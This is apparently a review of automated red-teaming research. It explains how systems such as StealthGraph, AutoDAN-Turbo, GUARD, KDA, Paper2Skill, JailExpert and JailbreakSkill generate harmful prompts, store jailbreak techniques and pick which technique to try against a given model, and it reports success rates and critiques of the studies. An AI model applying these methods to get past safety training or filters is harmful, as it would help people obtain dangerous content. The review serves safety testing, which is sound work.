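Yan, Sun and colleagues warn in *Confusion is the Final Barrier* that a jailbroken model may imitate the style of a harmful answer without having the knowledge to give a real one, and that a judge model may accept the imitation. The risk is greatest in specialised fields, where a confident but wrong answer is hard for a non-specialist to spot.

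### Choosing subjects from a knowledge graph

Zheng and colleagues, who first released their system as RiskAtlas, store domain knowledge as a graph. They aim to build a reusable set of harmful requests in medicine, finance, law and education for testing and safety training.

The graph comes from Wikidata, a free database of linked facts. For each field, the researchers choose a few broad starting points, such as medicine, disease and medication. A program then follows links from these for up to three steps. It uses only the four kinds of link that mark one thing as an instance of another, a subclass of it, a part of it, or a whole that contains it. To keep out obscure entries, the program drops any with Wikipedia articles in too few languages. The threshold is 80 for medicine, 25 for law and education, and 20 for finance.

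These choices limit how specialised the knowledge can be. None of the four links can record that one drug interacts with another, for example. The graph mostly supplies subjects with short descriptions and neighbours, so any deeper knowledge has to come from the attacker model's training. The popularity threshold also removes rare drugs and diseases, although Tu and colleagues argue that existing test sets are weakest on such uncommon knowledge.

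The attacker model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B without safety training, receives one entity at a time with its surroundings in the graph, a harm category such as privacy or fraud, and some example prompts from a general test set. It writes two prompts for each of ten categories, or 20 per entity, so a graph with 500 entities would produce 10,000 starting prompts.

### Two filters

Many combinations of entity and category make little sense, so the program discards weak prompts without querying any target. The first filter uses a safety classifier from IBM, which reads a prompt X and assigns probabilities to the labels "unsafe" and "safe". The harmfulness score is

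S(X) = p(unsafe | X) / (p(unsafe | X) + p(safe | X))

The division is necessary because the classifier also assigns some probability to other words. Suppose it assigns 0.72 to "unsafe" and 0.06 to "safe". The score is 0.72 / 0.78, or about 0.92, and the prompt passes the threshold of 0.9. With 0.60 for "unsafe" and 0.20 for "safe", the score would be 0.75 and the program would discard the prompt.

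The second filter is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a prompt of N tokens x(1), …, x(N),

PPL(X) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens and each probability comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. The program keeps prompts with a perplexity of 40 or less, which removes garbled text.

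Both filters have side effects. The first keeps only prompts that a safety classifier flags as harmful with high confidence, and other safety systems are likely to flag many of them too. This helps explain why the prompts have a low ASR before rewriting. The second may remove some of the most technical prompts, because GPT-2 probably assigns low probability to specialist terms.

### Rewriting the prompts

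The next stage makes each prompt less explicit while trying to keep its aim. The attacker model rewrites the prompt in every round, and in even-numbered rounds it also gets a "context card" that summarises the entity's description, neighbours and links in the graph.

A quality model checks whether the new version is fluent and still has the original harmful aim. If the version passes, the program sends it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and an evaluator decides whether the response would help someone achieve that aim. The loop ends at the first success or after ten rounds. If no version succeeds, the program keeps the latest one that passed the quality check.

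Zheng and colleagues distinguish StealthGraph from earlier jailbreak methods because it uses the target's responses only to decide when to stop. But they also describe passing information about failures to the next rewrite, which makes the process resemble PAIR. They roughly estimate that StealthGraph uses 17,500 input tokens per request, compared with about 8,700 for PAIR and 14,200 for TAP.

Within ten rounds, the share of prompts that got a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranged from 29% in medicine to 43% in the most successful field. Adding knowledge from the graph to every rewrite, using context cards alone, worked less well than plain rewriting. Context cards succeeded on 25.8% of prompts within ten rounds and 37.9% within 30, compared with 28.3% and 42.2% for plain rewriting. Alternating the two methods did slightly better than either alone, at 29.0% and 45.1%, perhaps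 because a second method can help when the first stops making progress.

### StealthGraph's attack results

Zheng and colleagues tested 200 prompts from each stage on six models not used in the rewriting. Three judge models classified each response, and an attack counted as successful if at least two classified the response as fulfilling the harmful aim. This is a much stricter test than counting replies. The last column covers only the rewritten prompts that had already succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All figures are ASR in percent.

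| Target | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Already successful subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0 | 57.0 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 47.0 | 75.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 17.0 | 74.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.0 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 39.5 | 76.0 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5 | 63.5 | 88.0 |
| Average | 15.2 | 61.6 | 84.9 |

The researchers removed the prompts that failed against a Llama model before measuring the 84.9% average, so it doesn't show how often the method produces working prompts. They selected prompts on nearly the same outcome they then measured. None of the six models tested was the one used for selection, so the figure does show that success on one model often carries over to others. But it isn't comparable with results on ordinary test sets, which would also look harder if they were filtered this way.

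The fairer figure is 61.6%, which includes prompts that never worked during rewriting. A rough calculation shows the effect of this selection. If about 35% of the rewritten prompts succeeded on the Llama model and had an ASR of 84.9% on the six test models, the other 65% must have had an ASR of about 49% to bring the overall average to 61.6%.

Rewriting raised the ASR of StealthGraph's prompts from 15.2% to 61.6%. Before rewriting, they succeeded less often than prompts from HarmfulQA, a general test set with an average ASR of 23.9%, but more often than prompts from two others, AdvBench (6.9%) and Do-Not-Answer (5.2%). Zheng and colleagues did not rewrite the general prompts in the same way, so their results give no reason to credit domain knowledge with the higher success rate.

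A second scoring method, which rates how specific and usable the harmful guidance is, gave similar averages of 18.8%, 69.4% and 85.5%. However, the rewriting sometimes softens the harm. One published example about law becomes a question a political scientist might ask in good faith about how advocacy groups could influence food policy in ways that widen inequality.

Newer models resisted much better. The three averages across Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 5.0%, 17.3% and 26.5%. The 17.3% was still higher than the average for any of the nine other test sets, the highest of which was WildJailbreak's 11.5%. On Gemini 3 Pro alone, the gap was only 22.0% to 19.5%, which chance could easily explain with 200 prompts.

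The researchers also checked how many prompts got past Llama Guard 4, a classifier that screens for unsafe content. It missed 52% of StealthGraph's rewritten prompts, which is lower than the 59% it missed in HarmfulQA and the 57.5% in Do-Not-Answer. Only StealthGraph's selected subset got through more often, at 75%. A classifier may be right to let a mild question through, so these rates are weaker evidence of danger than a judge's assessment of the final answer.

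### Coverage of specialised fields

The best argument for using domain knowledge is that general test sets leave large gaps. Tu and colleagues had annotators label each of their 12,974 prompts with the field of knowledge needed to answer it. Police matters made up 46.5%, sociology 23.7%, economics 11.7% and law 1.9%. Six fields, including chemistry, pharmacy and computer science, together made up 1.3%. Another 8.7% were "unknown", which is one of the study's 13 domains. A model could have a low overall ASR on this collection and still give dangerous advice about medicines.

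A generator that works from passages can fill such a gap quickly. Tu and colleagues gave theirs the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on hazardous chemicals, a subject almost absent from its training data. Two safety researchers with computer science degrees wrote prompts from the same material and could revise them after seeing ChatGPT's responses. The generator's prompts got a higher average harmfulness score on Vicuna and similar scores on the other seven targets. However, neither writer was a chemist, and the scores came from the same doubtful judge. The experiment suggests that the generator can save a safety researcher some drafting, but it doesn't show that the questions are the ones a chemist would worry about.

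StealthGraph makes coverage more systematic because it tries every harm category on every entity. Adding the graph when generating prompts reduced Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the prompts share, from 38.95 to 32.98, which means their wording was more varied. Naming a different entity in each prompt would itself produce some of this variety, so the result is only indirect evidence that the prompts test a wider range of risks.

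The method also partly determines the mix of harms. For every entity, each of the ten categories starts with 10% of the prompts. After filtering, disinformation made up 16.1% of the education prompts, and privacy made up 14.1% of the medical ones. These figures reflect which prompts passed the two filters, not how often teachers or doctors encounter each kind of harm.

*TRIDENT* (2025), a more laborious alternative, contains 2,635 harmful prompts in finance, law and medicine. It compiles principles for each field, then uses jailbroken models to write prompts that violate them. Three experts in the relevant field labelled each prompt and a matching safe response. The principles tie each question to a recognised standard, whereas StealthGraph applies the same ten general categories whether its subject is a disease, a bond or a school.

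On the three newer models, *TRIDENT* had an average ASR of 6.0%, close to the 5.0% for StealthGraph's prompts before rewriting. A graph and two automatic filters can therefore produce requests that models refuse about as often as expert-checked ones, and in far greater numbers. Similar refusal rates don't show that the requests are equally relevant, however. Zheng and colleagues describe no review by specialists, so some of the additional requests may be ones that a doctor or lawyer would consider harmless or irrelevant.

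## Collecting and storing known techniques

Domain knowledge gives a generator new topics to ask about, but getting a safety-trained model to answer takes technique. Most of the attacker models described so far work out their techniques from general training and a few instructions. Researchers have tried to add to these by collecting techniques from users' conversations, attack logs, websites and research papers. Five systems show the main ways of storing them.

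### Tactics from users' conversations

Many people try to jailbreak chatbots without a research purpose, and some attempts end up in public collections of conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that extracts tactics from two of these collections. The researchers started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent each prompt to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful response.

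Researchers read about 200 of the collected jailbreak prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then processed the whole set, separating each underlying request from the tactics around it. For each tactic, it recorded an excerpt, a reason for the label and, if the tactic was new, a definition. This produced 105,438 items. A program embedded the definitions and grouped similar ones into 5,688 clusters.

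The same procedure found only 162 clusters in prompts written by PAIR, and the researchers conclude that users' prompts contain the richest set of tactics. However, they analysed only 400 prompts from PAIR and almost 17,000 from users. PAIR's set has more clusters per prompt, 0.41 compared with 0.34, but this ratio favours PAIR because new clusters become rarer as a sample grows. Comparing samples of equal size would show which source has the wider range of tactics.

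An entry is also little evidence of how well a tactic works, because GPT-4 labelled every tactic it found, about six per prompt, and some of them may have contributed nothing to the prompt's success.

WildTeaming writes a test prompt by drawing several tactics at random and having an attacker model apply them to a request. Two classifiers then discard prompts that have drifted off topic or are no longer harmful. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that these random draws make no use of earlier successes.

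On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, WildTeaming succeeded about as often as PAIR, with 79.9% compared with 78.6% on GPT-4. It was much better at finding several different jailbreaks for the same request. The researchers measured this with an average,

(ASR(1) + ASR(2) + … + ASR(5)) / 5

where ASR(i) is the share of requests for which a method finds at least i distinct successful prompts in 30 attempts. Two prompts count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. A method that finds one jailbreak for every request but never a second scores 20%. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%. Random draws may be a poor way to find the strongest prompt, but they are a good way to avoid writing the same one twice.

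### Written strategies from attack logs

AutoDAN-Turbo shares two authors with AutoDAN, but it isn't a genetic algorithm. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, start with an empty store and fill it from the attack loop:

1. The attacker model tries each request up to 150 times without any stored strategy, and the program logs every prompt, response and score.
2. The program picks two log entries for the same request at random. If one scored higher, a summariser model compares the two prompts and describes what improved.
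3. The program stores this description as a name, a short definition and an example. The summariser sees the existing names and definitions so that it can avoid duplicates.

In later runs, the program compares each prompt with the one before it, so the store keeps growing.

The program indexes each strategy by the embedding of the target's response to the weaker prompt. If the target gives a similar response, the change that helped last time may help again. Ordinary retrieval would search by the new request instead. The first attempt on a request uses no strategy, because there is no response to look up yet. On later attempts, the program finds the 2k entries with the closest responses and keeps the k that raised the score most.

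Suppose k is 2 and these are the four closest entries:

| Entry | Similarity to the latest response | Earlier rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Technique B | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| Technique C | 0.84 | 6.0 |
| Technique D | 0.79 | 3.0 |

The program keeps B and C but never uses A, although A is the closest match. Because C's rise is above 5, the attacker model receives only C. If the highest rise had been between 2 and 5, the model would have received every retained strategy in that range and could have combined them. If the highest had been below 2, the program would have told the model to avoid the retained strategies and find another.

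The stored rise is weak evidence that a strategy works, because two prompts can differ in many ways and the summariser may attribute the rise to the wrong difference. The published algorithm also only adds entries, whereas REPRO lowers its estimate of a strategy that keeps failing.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 400 HarmBench requests and eight models. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the average ASR was 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. The ASR on GPT-4 Turbo was 88.5%. A version with a smaller attacker had an ASR of 1.6% on Claude 2.1, below PAIR's 2.8%.

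Before the final test, AutoDAN-Turbo had gone through the same 400 requests five times. The other methods got the same total number of iterations but had no way to reuse what they learned. This prior exposure explains little of AutoDAN-Turbo's lead, since its attack success rate fell by less than 4% on requests from other test sets.

With the finished store, AutoDAN-Turbo needed 6.72 queries per success on average, compared with 51.70 for TAP. But the main learning stage used about 50,000 queries per target, so at a saving of 45 queries per success, the store reduces the total number of queries only after roughly 1,100 successes. The store also let AutoDAN-Turbo keep improving with more queries per request. Its ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 24.3% at 25 queries to 36.6% at 125, while PAIR and TAP stopped improving by 25.

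### Fragments in a graph

*GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses official guidelines to decide what to ask and a graph of old jailbreak prompts to decide how to ask it. The guidelines, from the European Union, the UK government and the US standards institute NIST, supply 101 rules. A language model plays four roles, which extract the principles behind a rule, imagine situations that would test them, write a question that invites a violation, and review the question. The reviewer keeps a question if it is harmful enough, resembles questions in existing test sets, and fits the rule better than three decoys.

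The generated questions can be only loosely connected to the rules. One EU rule concerns whether developers have assessed their system's effect on fundamental rights. The questions generated from it are requests for help with violating people's rights. A model should refuse them, but its refusal doesn't show whether the developer did the assessment. New questions must also resemble existing ones, which makes it harder to discover new kinds of harm.

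If the target refuses a question, the second part of GUARD looks for a scenario in which it will answer. The researchers took 78 prompts from a website called Jailbreak Chat and cut them into fragments of eight kinds, according to what each does in the prompt. The graph links each kind to its fragments and gives common fragments more weight. A random walk then picks one fragment of each kind. The probability of moving from fragment j of one kind to fragment k of the next is

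P(j → k) = W(k)

where W(k) is the weight of fragment k. If three fragments of the same kind occur six times, three times and once, the walk picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, whatever it picked before. Since j doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the walk takes no account of which fragments work well together. A table with eight weighted columns would do the same job.

A language model joins the fragments into readable text. The system then revises the text for up to ten rounds, stopping once the target's response differs enough from a standard refusal. It splits successful scenarios into fragments and adds these to the graph.

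On 500 questions per model, success rates ranged from 68.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 86.0% on Vicuna 13B. Jin and colleagues report an average of 82%, which can't be right, because the seven rates they list average 77.6% and a perfect score on the eighth model would raise that only to 80.4%. The measure is lenient because a response can differ from a refusal without being harmful. However, people in a small survey did rate a sample of the responses as harmful.

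It is hard to tell how much the graph contributes. Sorting fragments by kind seems useful, since success fell sharply when the researchers drew them from an unsorted list, partly because the resulting text was repetitive and made little sense. But much of the system's performance comes from rewriting, as replacing the model that suggests revisions with random synonym swaps cut success on GPT-4 by 42.8%.

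### Several attackers in one model

Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *KDA*, trained a single model, the Knowledge-Distilled Attacker, to use the techniques of AutoDAN, PAIR and GPTFuzzer. They ran each of these three attackers against four targets and collected 50 successful prompts per pairing, 600 in total. GPT-4o wrote another 200 that mix the three styles. The researchers labelled each prompt with its style and fine-tuned Vicuna 13B on 80% of them.

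KDA's trained attacker model writes a prompt from a request and a style label, and needs no long instructions or history of earlier attempts. What it has learned about jailbreaking is stored in its weights, so KDA has no knowledge store in the usual sense. The only record available during a run is a count of successes for each style, which the program can use to favour styles that have worked.

In the fairest comparison, every method was allowed 30 queries on each of 50 requests. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent. AutoDAN has no results on the two commercial models because it needs the target model's probabilities.

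| Target | AutoDAN | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 16 | 22 | 38 | 84 |
| Vicuna 7B | 62 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 74 | 88 | 98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 34 | 78 | 88 |

KDA matched or beat its teacher methods on all four targets. It was trained only on their successful attacks, and it could switch styles when one failed. However, those attacks were on the same four targets.

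In a second test, Liang and colleagues ran KDA on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 120 queries each, and included target models it had not been trained against. KDA succeeded on 83.5% of requests against Llama 2 13B, a close relative of a training target, but on only 4.5% against Claude 2.1. The researchers compared these results with published rates for other methods, without knowing those methods' query budgets. In that comparison, a version of TAP did better on GPT-4 Turbo, at 81.9% to KDA's 64.0%.

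### Research papers as structured skills

Papers on jailbreaking describe techniques in detail, but someone usually has to turn each description into a working test. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. A language model reads the paper and any available code, then fills in a structured record of when the technique applies, its steps in order, when to stop, and what a tester may vary. Each major claim in the record has a link to the supporting passage and a confidence rating.

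An automatic check looks for missing fields, vague steps and unusable links. Fixed rules then turn the record into a skill, which is a package of instructions and templates. This step uses no language model, so the same record always produces the same skill. Finally, a generator combines the skill with a harmful request and writes either one message or a series. It writes the whole series in advance, so the current system can't fully reproduce methods such as PAIR, which revise the prompt after each refusal.

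Building a skill took about 33,000 tokens per paper. Jailbreak Foundry, a system that writes runnable code for each paper, used 3.86 million on a different sample. The saving matters less in a large test because generating each test case from a finished skill took another 70,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues compared the attack success rates (ASR) of six skills with those reported in the original papers. The average ASR was 72.65%, close to the published average of 72.86%, but only because large differences cancelled out. Individual rates differed from the published ones by 16.7 percentage points on average. One skill reached 65.5% when the original paper reported 28.0%, and another reached 53.0% when the original reported 87.0%. A rate far above the original is also a warning sign, because the generator may have added ideas that weren't in the paper.

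Another experiment suggests that the generator itself contributes substantially to the success rate. The researchers built skills from different parts of nine papers and ran 180 tests on GPT-4o for each version. Excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each paper gave the highest success rate, 60.6%. A single background paragraph gave 32.2%, close to the 35.0% from an automatically chosen paragraph about the method. Very little information about the technique was therefore enough to reach about half of the highest rate.

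The links to evidence make errors easier to find. In model-based scoring, 93% of the links pointed to a passage that supported the claim, but 10% of the skills still contained a severe error. The attack success rate was 87.5% for the full system, 69.2% for skills built without links, and 62.2% for skills built without the structured record. These differences may have other causes, because Wu and colleagues could not confirm that the full system had used equivalent source text and settings to the other two versions.

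In the largest test, Paper2Skill turned 30 papers into 30 skills and tried them on three models. The attack success rate (ASR) varied widely by model, from 90.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro to 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8.

### Comparing the forms of storage

The five systems were tested with different targets, judges and budgets, so their success rates can't be compared to determine which form of storage is best. The systems differ clearly in how a tester can update and inspect them.

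| Form | Adding a technique | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic clusters (WildTeaming) | Extract tactics from new conversations | Definitions and excerpts |
| Written strategies (AutoDAN-Turbo) | Write an entry or let the loop add one | The strategy, an example and the rise in score |
| Graph of fragments (GUARD) | Cut up another prompt | Separate phrases and their weights |
| Model weights (KDA) | Collect successful prompts and retrain | The training examples, but not what the model learned from them |
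| Structured skills (Paper2Skill) | Process another paper | Each step and the passage behind it |

Only AutoDAN-Turbo measured the effect of adding techniques by hand. Seven techniques from published papers were added to the store after the system had stopped finding new ones. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Adding them at the start, when the store was empty, raised it only to 90.2%. Liu and colleagues think the later additions helped more because the system could combine them with its own strategies. Larger stores make selection harder. JailExpert and JailbreakSkill address this problem, while Mastermind and RedDarwin focus on improving the entries.

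Updating KDA is harder because it requires new successful jailbreak prompts as well as retraining. In the HarmBench results that Liang and colleagues cite, PAIR succeeded on 2.5% of requests against Claude 2.1. At that rate, collecting 50 examples would take about 2,000 requests. KDA's weights are therefore hardest to update for the well-defended models that testers most need to study.

AutoDAN-Turbo also provides the best evidence on transfer. Liu and colleagues built a store of 21 strategies on Llama 2 7B and used it unchanged on six other models. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the average ASR was 52.4%, close to the same attacker's 56.4% in the main experiment. The attacker's ability mattered more. Against Llama 3 70B, the 21 strategies gave an ASR of 41.3% when Llama 2 7B applied them and 58.8% when Llama 3 70B did. A tester can therefore get better results from the same store by switching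 to a better attacker.

GUARD's finished scenarios also transferred between models, succeeding more than 60% of the time for every pair tested. But Jin and colleagues moved complete texts, so this is weak evidence about the graph itself. KDA's low score on Claude 2.1 doesn't show that weights transfer worse than text, because nearly every method failed on that model.

Stored techniques tend to become less effective as developers improve their models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer releases. Entries tied closely to particular wording probably lose value faster. Jin and colleagues observe that developers quickly block prompts that appear on public websites, which is why GUARD replaces the parts that no longer work. General strategies should last longer than fragments because an attacker model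 can express them in new words, but none of these studies tested a stored collection across successive model releases.

The index used to find stored strategies can go out of date before the strategies do. AutoDAN-Turbo looks up strategies by comparing responses, and most of its stored responses come from models that refused outright. A newer model such as GPT-5 may give a safe partial answer instead, so the program could retrieve the wrong strategies. A skill from Paper2Skill doesn't depend on past responses, and the tester can check its source to see how old the technique is and which models it originally worked on.

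Old techniques can also become useful again. In Franco's tests, which also appear in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one-shot persuasion succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and hardly ever against Fable 5, but it succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The attacker model also changed, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a tester who deleted the technique after its poor result on Fable 5 would have missed a weakness in the next release, so it is safer to keep failed techniques and record which models they failed on.

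## Choosing which technique to try

A store of techniques saves queries only if the generator tries a suitable entry early. If a tester is limited to ten queries per request, a technique ranked eleventh is never tried. AutoDAN-Turbo chooses techniques by comparing the target's latest response with stored ones. Other systems look for similar past attempts, keep running scores, consider the application under test, or train a policy to choose.

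### How much depends on the choice

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a library of 16 skills from research papers, public code and websites. Five are fixed programs, and the other 11 are written instructions that a small language model follows. The researchers tried every skill once on every request in two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, against eight target models. A response counted as a success only if the judge gave it five out of five.

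The skill with the highest average succeeded on 42.1% of requests. Choosing the best skill for each combination of target and test set, which the researchers could do only afterwards, raised this to 54.0%. At least one of the 16 skills succeeded on 72.6% of requests. Matching the skill to the target and test set therefore adds roughly 12 percentage points, and matching it to the individual request adds up to 18.6 more.

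The second gain is probably an overestimate, because the 72.6% comes from 16 attempts per request and the 54.0% from one.

The evidence that the best skill depends on the target is stronger. The skill with the highest average never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench. A different skill did best there, and another did best against Gemini 3.1 Pro on both test sets. Weak skills were also useful. On HarmBench, an average of 10.8 skills per target solved at least one request that no other skill solved, although a single success among 400 requests may be luck.

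### Similarity to earlier attempts

*Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes JailExpert, which stores each attempt as a record of the original request, the full prompt, the pattern that turned one into the other, and counts of successes and failures. The researchers filled the store by running four published methods, including GPTFuzzer, on a separate set of requests and keeping the successes, which produced between 163 and 328 records per target.

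Trying hundreds of records in turn would waste queries, so JailExpert first groups them by technique. The embedding of a full prompt reflects its subject as well as its technique. To remove most of the subject, the program subtracts the embedding of the request:

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I)

where Φ is the embedding model, J is the full prompt and I is the original request. Two prompts about different crimes should have similar values of Δ if they use the same technique. The program groups records by Δ and picks a representative pattern for each group, favouring patterns that are common in the group and have often worked.

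A new request then goes through these steps:

1. The program applies each group's representative pattern to the request, which gives one candidate prompt per group.
2. It calculates Δ for each candidate and compares it with the centre of that candidate's group.
3. It sends the candidate with the closest match to the target.
4. If the candidate fails, the program picks a record from the same group and applies that record's pattern.
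5. If the second prompt also fails, the program moves to the group with the next closest match.

In step 4, the program picks the record with the highest value of

similarity between the new and stored requests × s / (s + f)

where s and f are the record's successes and failures. Suppose record A has a similarity of 0.80 and has worked three times in ten, while record B has a similarity of 0.60 and has worked nine times in 12. A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.45, so the program uses B's pattern. The rule makes no allowance for small numbers, however. A record with one success and no failures has a success rate of 100%, higher than that of a record that has worked 99 times in 100.

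A more serious weakness is that JailExpert ranks groups by whether a technique has changed the new request in its usual way, which is no evidence that the target is vulnerable to that technique. Past results affect the choice of pattern within a group but not the order of the groups. JailExpert could therefore start with a group that has failed many times against the same target.

Even so, most successes took no more than four queries on most targets. When Wang and colleagues removed the second choice within each group, success fell noticeably on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. Removing the representative patterns or not updating the counts mattered mainly when the query budget was small. With a larger budget, the program tries more groups anyway, so a poor first choice has less effect.

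A varied store also helped. JailExpert succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 2 7B when the store held records from all four methods, compared with 26% to 85% when it held records from only one, depending on the method. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since a more varied store tends to produce more groups and the program tries up to two prompts per group.

Records from one target were often useful on another. Using only records from GPT-4 Turbo, JailExpert succeeded on 99% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 91% using Llama's own records. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the GPT-4 Turbo records did worse than the model's own, at 89% compared with 96%. The test set had 110 requests, so each difference is only about eight requests. One would expect a ranking that takes little account of the target to transfer well, but all these models are old and have much in common.

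### Running statistics

A program can learn a target's weaknesses by recording how well each technique works against it. Statisticians call choosing the next technique a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. Each technique is like a machine with an unknown payout, and each query is a play that reveals only what the chosen machine pays. Staying with the best technique so far is safe, but another might work better.

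The first stage of JailbreakSkill uses a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB), the rule that GPTFuzzer's developers tested for choosing templates. Skill j gets a separate score for each risk category r, such as fraud:

UCB(j, r) = z̄(j, r) + β √(ln N(r) / n(j, r))

Within that category, z̄ is the skill's mean judge score, n is the number of its trials, and N is the total number of trials across all skills. Wen and colleagues set the constant β to 0.45.

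Suppose the program has made 24 attempts in a category, and that scores run from 0 to 1.

| Technique | Trials | Mean score | Bonus for few trials | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| B | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The program tries B first, despite its lower mean. If B scores 0, the program updates the figures and tries A, because it uses each skill at most once per request. If A then scores 1, A starts the next request ahead of B, 0.606 to 0.603.

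The choice depends on the scale of the scores. The judge in the experiments gave scores from 1 to 5, and Wen and colleagues don't mention converting them. On that scale, the equivalent means are 2.6 for A and 2.2 for B. With the same bonuses, A scores 2.78 and B scores 2.60, so the program tries A first. If the program used the raw scores, a β of 0.45 made it favor unfamiliar skills much less than you would expect from the formula.

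The program first tries skills it has not yet used in a category, in the order the library lists them. Every request in a new category therefore starts with an untried skill until none remain, which can take up to 16 requests. In a small category, the statistics may hardly affect the choice. For each request, the program stops at the first success or after ten skills. Requests it fails to solve go to a second stage, which writes new skills.

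This rule did better than trying the same skills in random order, but its averages are biased. The first skill is tried on every request, while the fifth is tried only on requests where the first four failed. The fifth skill's average will therefore be lower even if it is just as good, which helps a skill that leads early keep its place. The rule also ignores which skills have just failed. If two skills use nearly the same trick and one has failed, the other is probably a poor choice for that request, but its score hardly changes.

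Thompson sampling is another common way to solve bandit problems. Like REPRO, the program keeps a probability distribution over each technique's success rate, but it draws one random value from each distribution instead of using the mean, then tries the technique with the highest draw. Suppose the program began by treating all success rates as equally likely, and technique A has since succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and technique B in 1 of 4. B gets the higher draw about 34% of the time, so the program usually tries A but still tries B regularly.

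*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested several bandit algorithms on 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models. Each algorithm tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 training requests, then applied what it had learned to 1,239 other requests. Trying all 70 on every training request would have taken about 633,000 queries per model.

With one attempt per new request, Thompson sampling succeeded 37 percentage points more often than picking jailbreaks uniformly at random. Much of the advantage comes from finding the right jailbreak for each model. On OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests, while a jailbreak that was among the strongest on the other models succeeded on only 6%. With five different jailbreaks allowed per request, the best average success rate rose to 97%. But the requests were fairly easy, since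 the models answered about 44% of them without any jailbreak.

The savings depend on having many requests. Algorithms that receive one result per request succeeded far less often when they had no training phase and had to learn on the final test set. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among attacker models trained in different styles, also needs enough queries to identify the best style with confidence. The styles it ends up choosing show developers where a particular model is weak.

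For a tester who needs just one good technique, it may be enough to try all 70 jailbreaks on about 129 requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. This takes as many attempts as the bandit's training phase. Shukla and colleagues object that this simpler plan can fail badly. They searched for an order of requests that would mislead it, and found one where it picked a jailbreak that later succeeded on 5.1% of requests, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling on the same order. In a random sample of 129 requests, however, a jailbreak that works 5% of the time is very unlikely to beat one that works 67% of the time.

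What an algorithm learns on one model can help it choose techniques for another. Choices learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 succeeded on 87% of requests against the 27-billion version, two percentage points below choices learned on the larger model itself. In a small trial on the commercial model Grok, choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests.

### The application and the state of the attack

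The systems described so far mostly treat the target as a general chatbot. Many products give a model a narrower job, such as writing code, and the model may be less likely to refuse a harmful request that fits that job. *RedAgent* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early system based on this idea. It first asks the application what it does and writes a harmful request related to that purpose. A planner model then reads a memory of strategies and past successes, and chooses a strategy for the attacker model to use.

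The researchers describe this as retrieval, but they acknowledge that the program simply pastes every memory entry into the planner's prompt. The planner makes the selection as it reads. After a failure, it has four options:

- It can return to the original aim if the prompt has drifted.
- It can change the strategy.
- It can have the attacker model write a different prompt with the same strategy.
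- It can send the same prompt again if the strategy has often worked and the failure looks like chance.

JailbreakSkill's first stage has no equivalent of the last option, because it never repeats a skill on the same request.

Pasting in the whole memory works only while the memory is small. Xu and colleagues tested different limits on 50 requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Maximum entries | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
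|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 60 | 52 | 76 | 92 | 72 |
| Average queries per success | 6.05 | 4.63 | 3.57 | 4.65 | 3.53 |

Success fell when the limit rose from 25 entries to 50, probably because the planner, also GPT-3.5 Turbo, handled long prompts poorly. Newer models would handle them better, but a store of thousands of entries would still need a filter.

Each entry normally includes the original request and its category, which helped the planner choose a strategy. When Xu and colleagues removed both, the success rate stayed at 92%, but the average number of queries per success rose from 4.65 to 9.

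It is less clear how much the information about the application helps. RedAgent got a harmful response from each of 60 popular custom versions of ChatGPT, averaging fewer than two queries per success, compared with 3.76 against the underlying GPT-4 model. But it wrote its own requests for the custom versions and used a fixed list for GPT-4, so it may have needed fewer queries because its own requests were easier.

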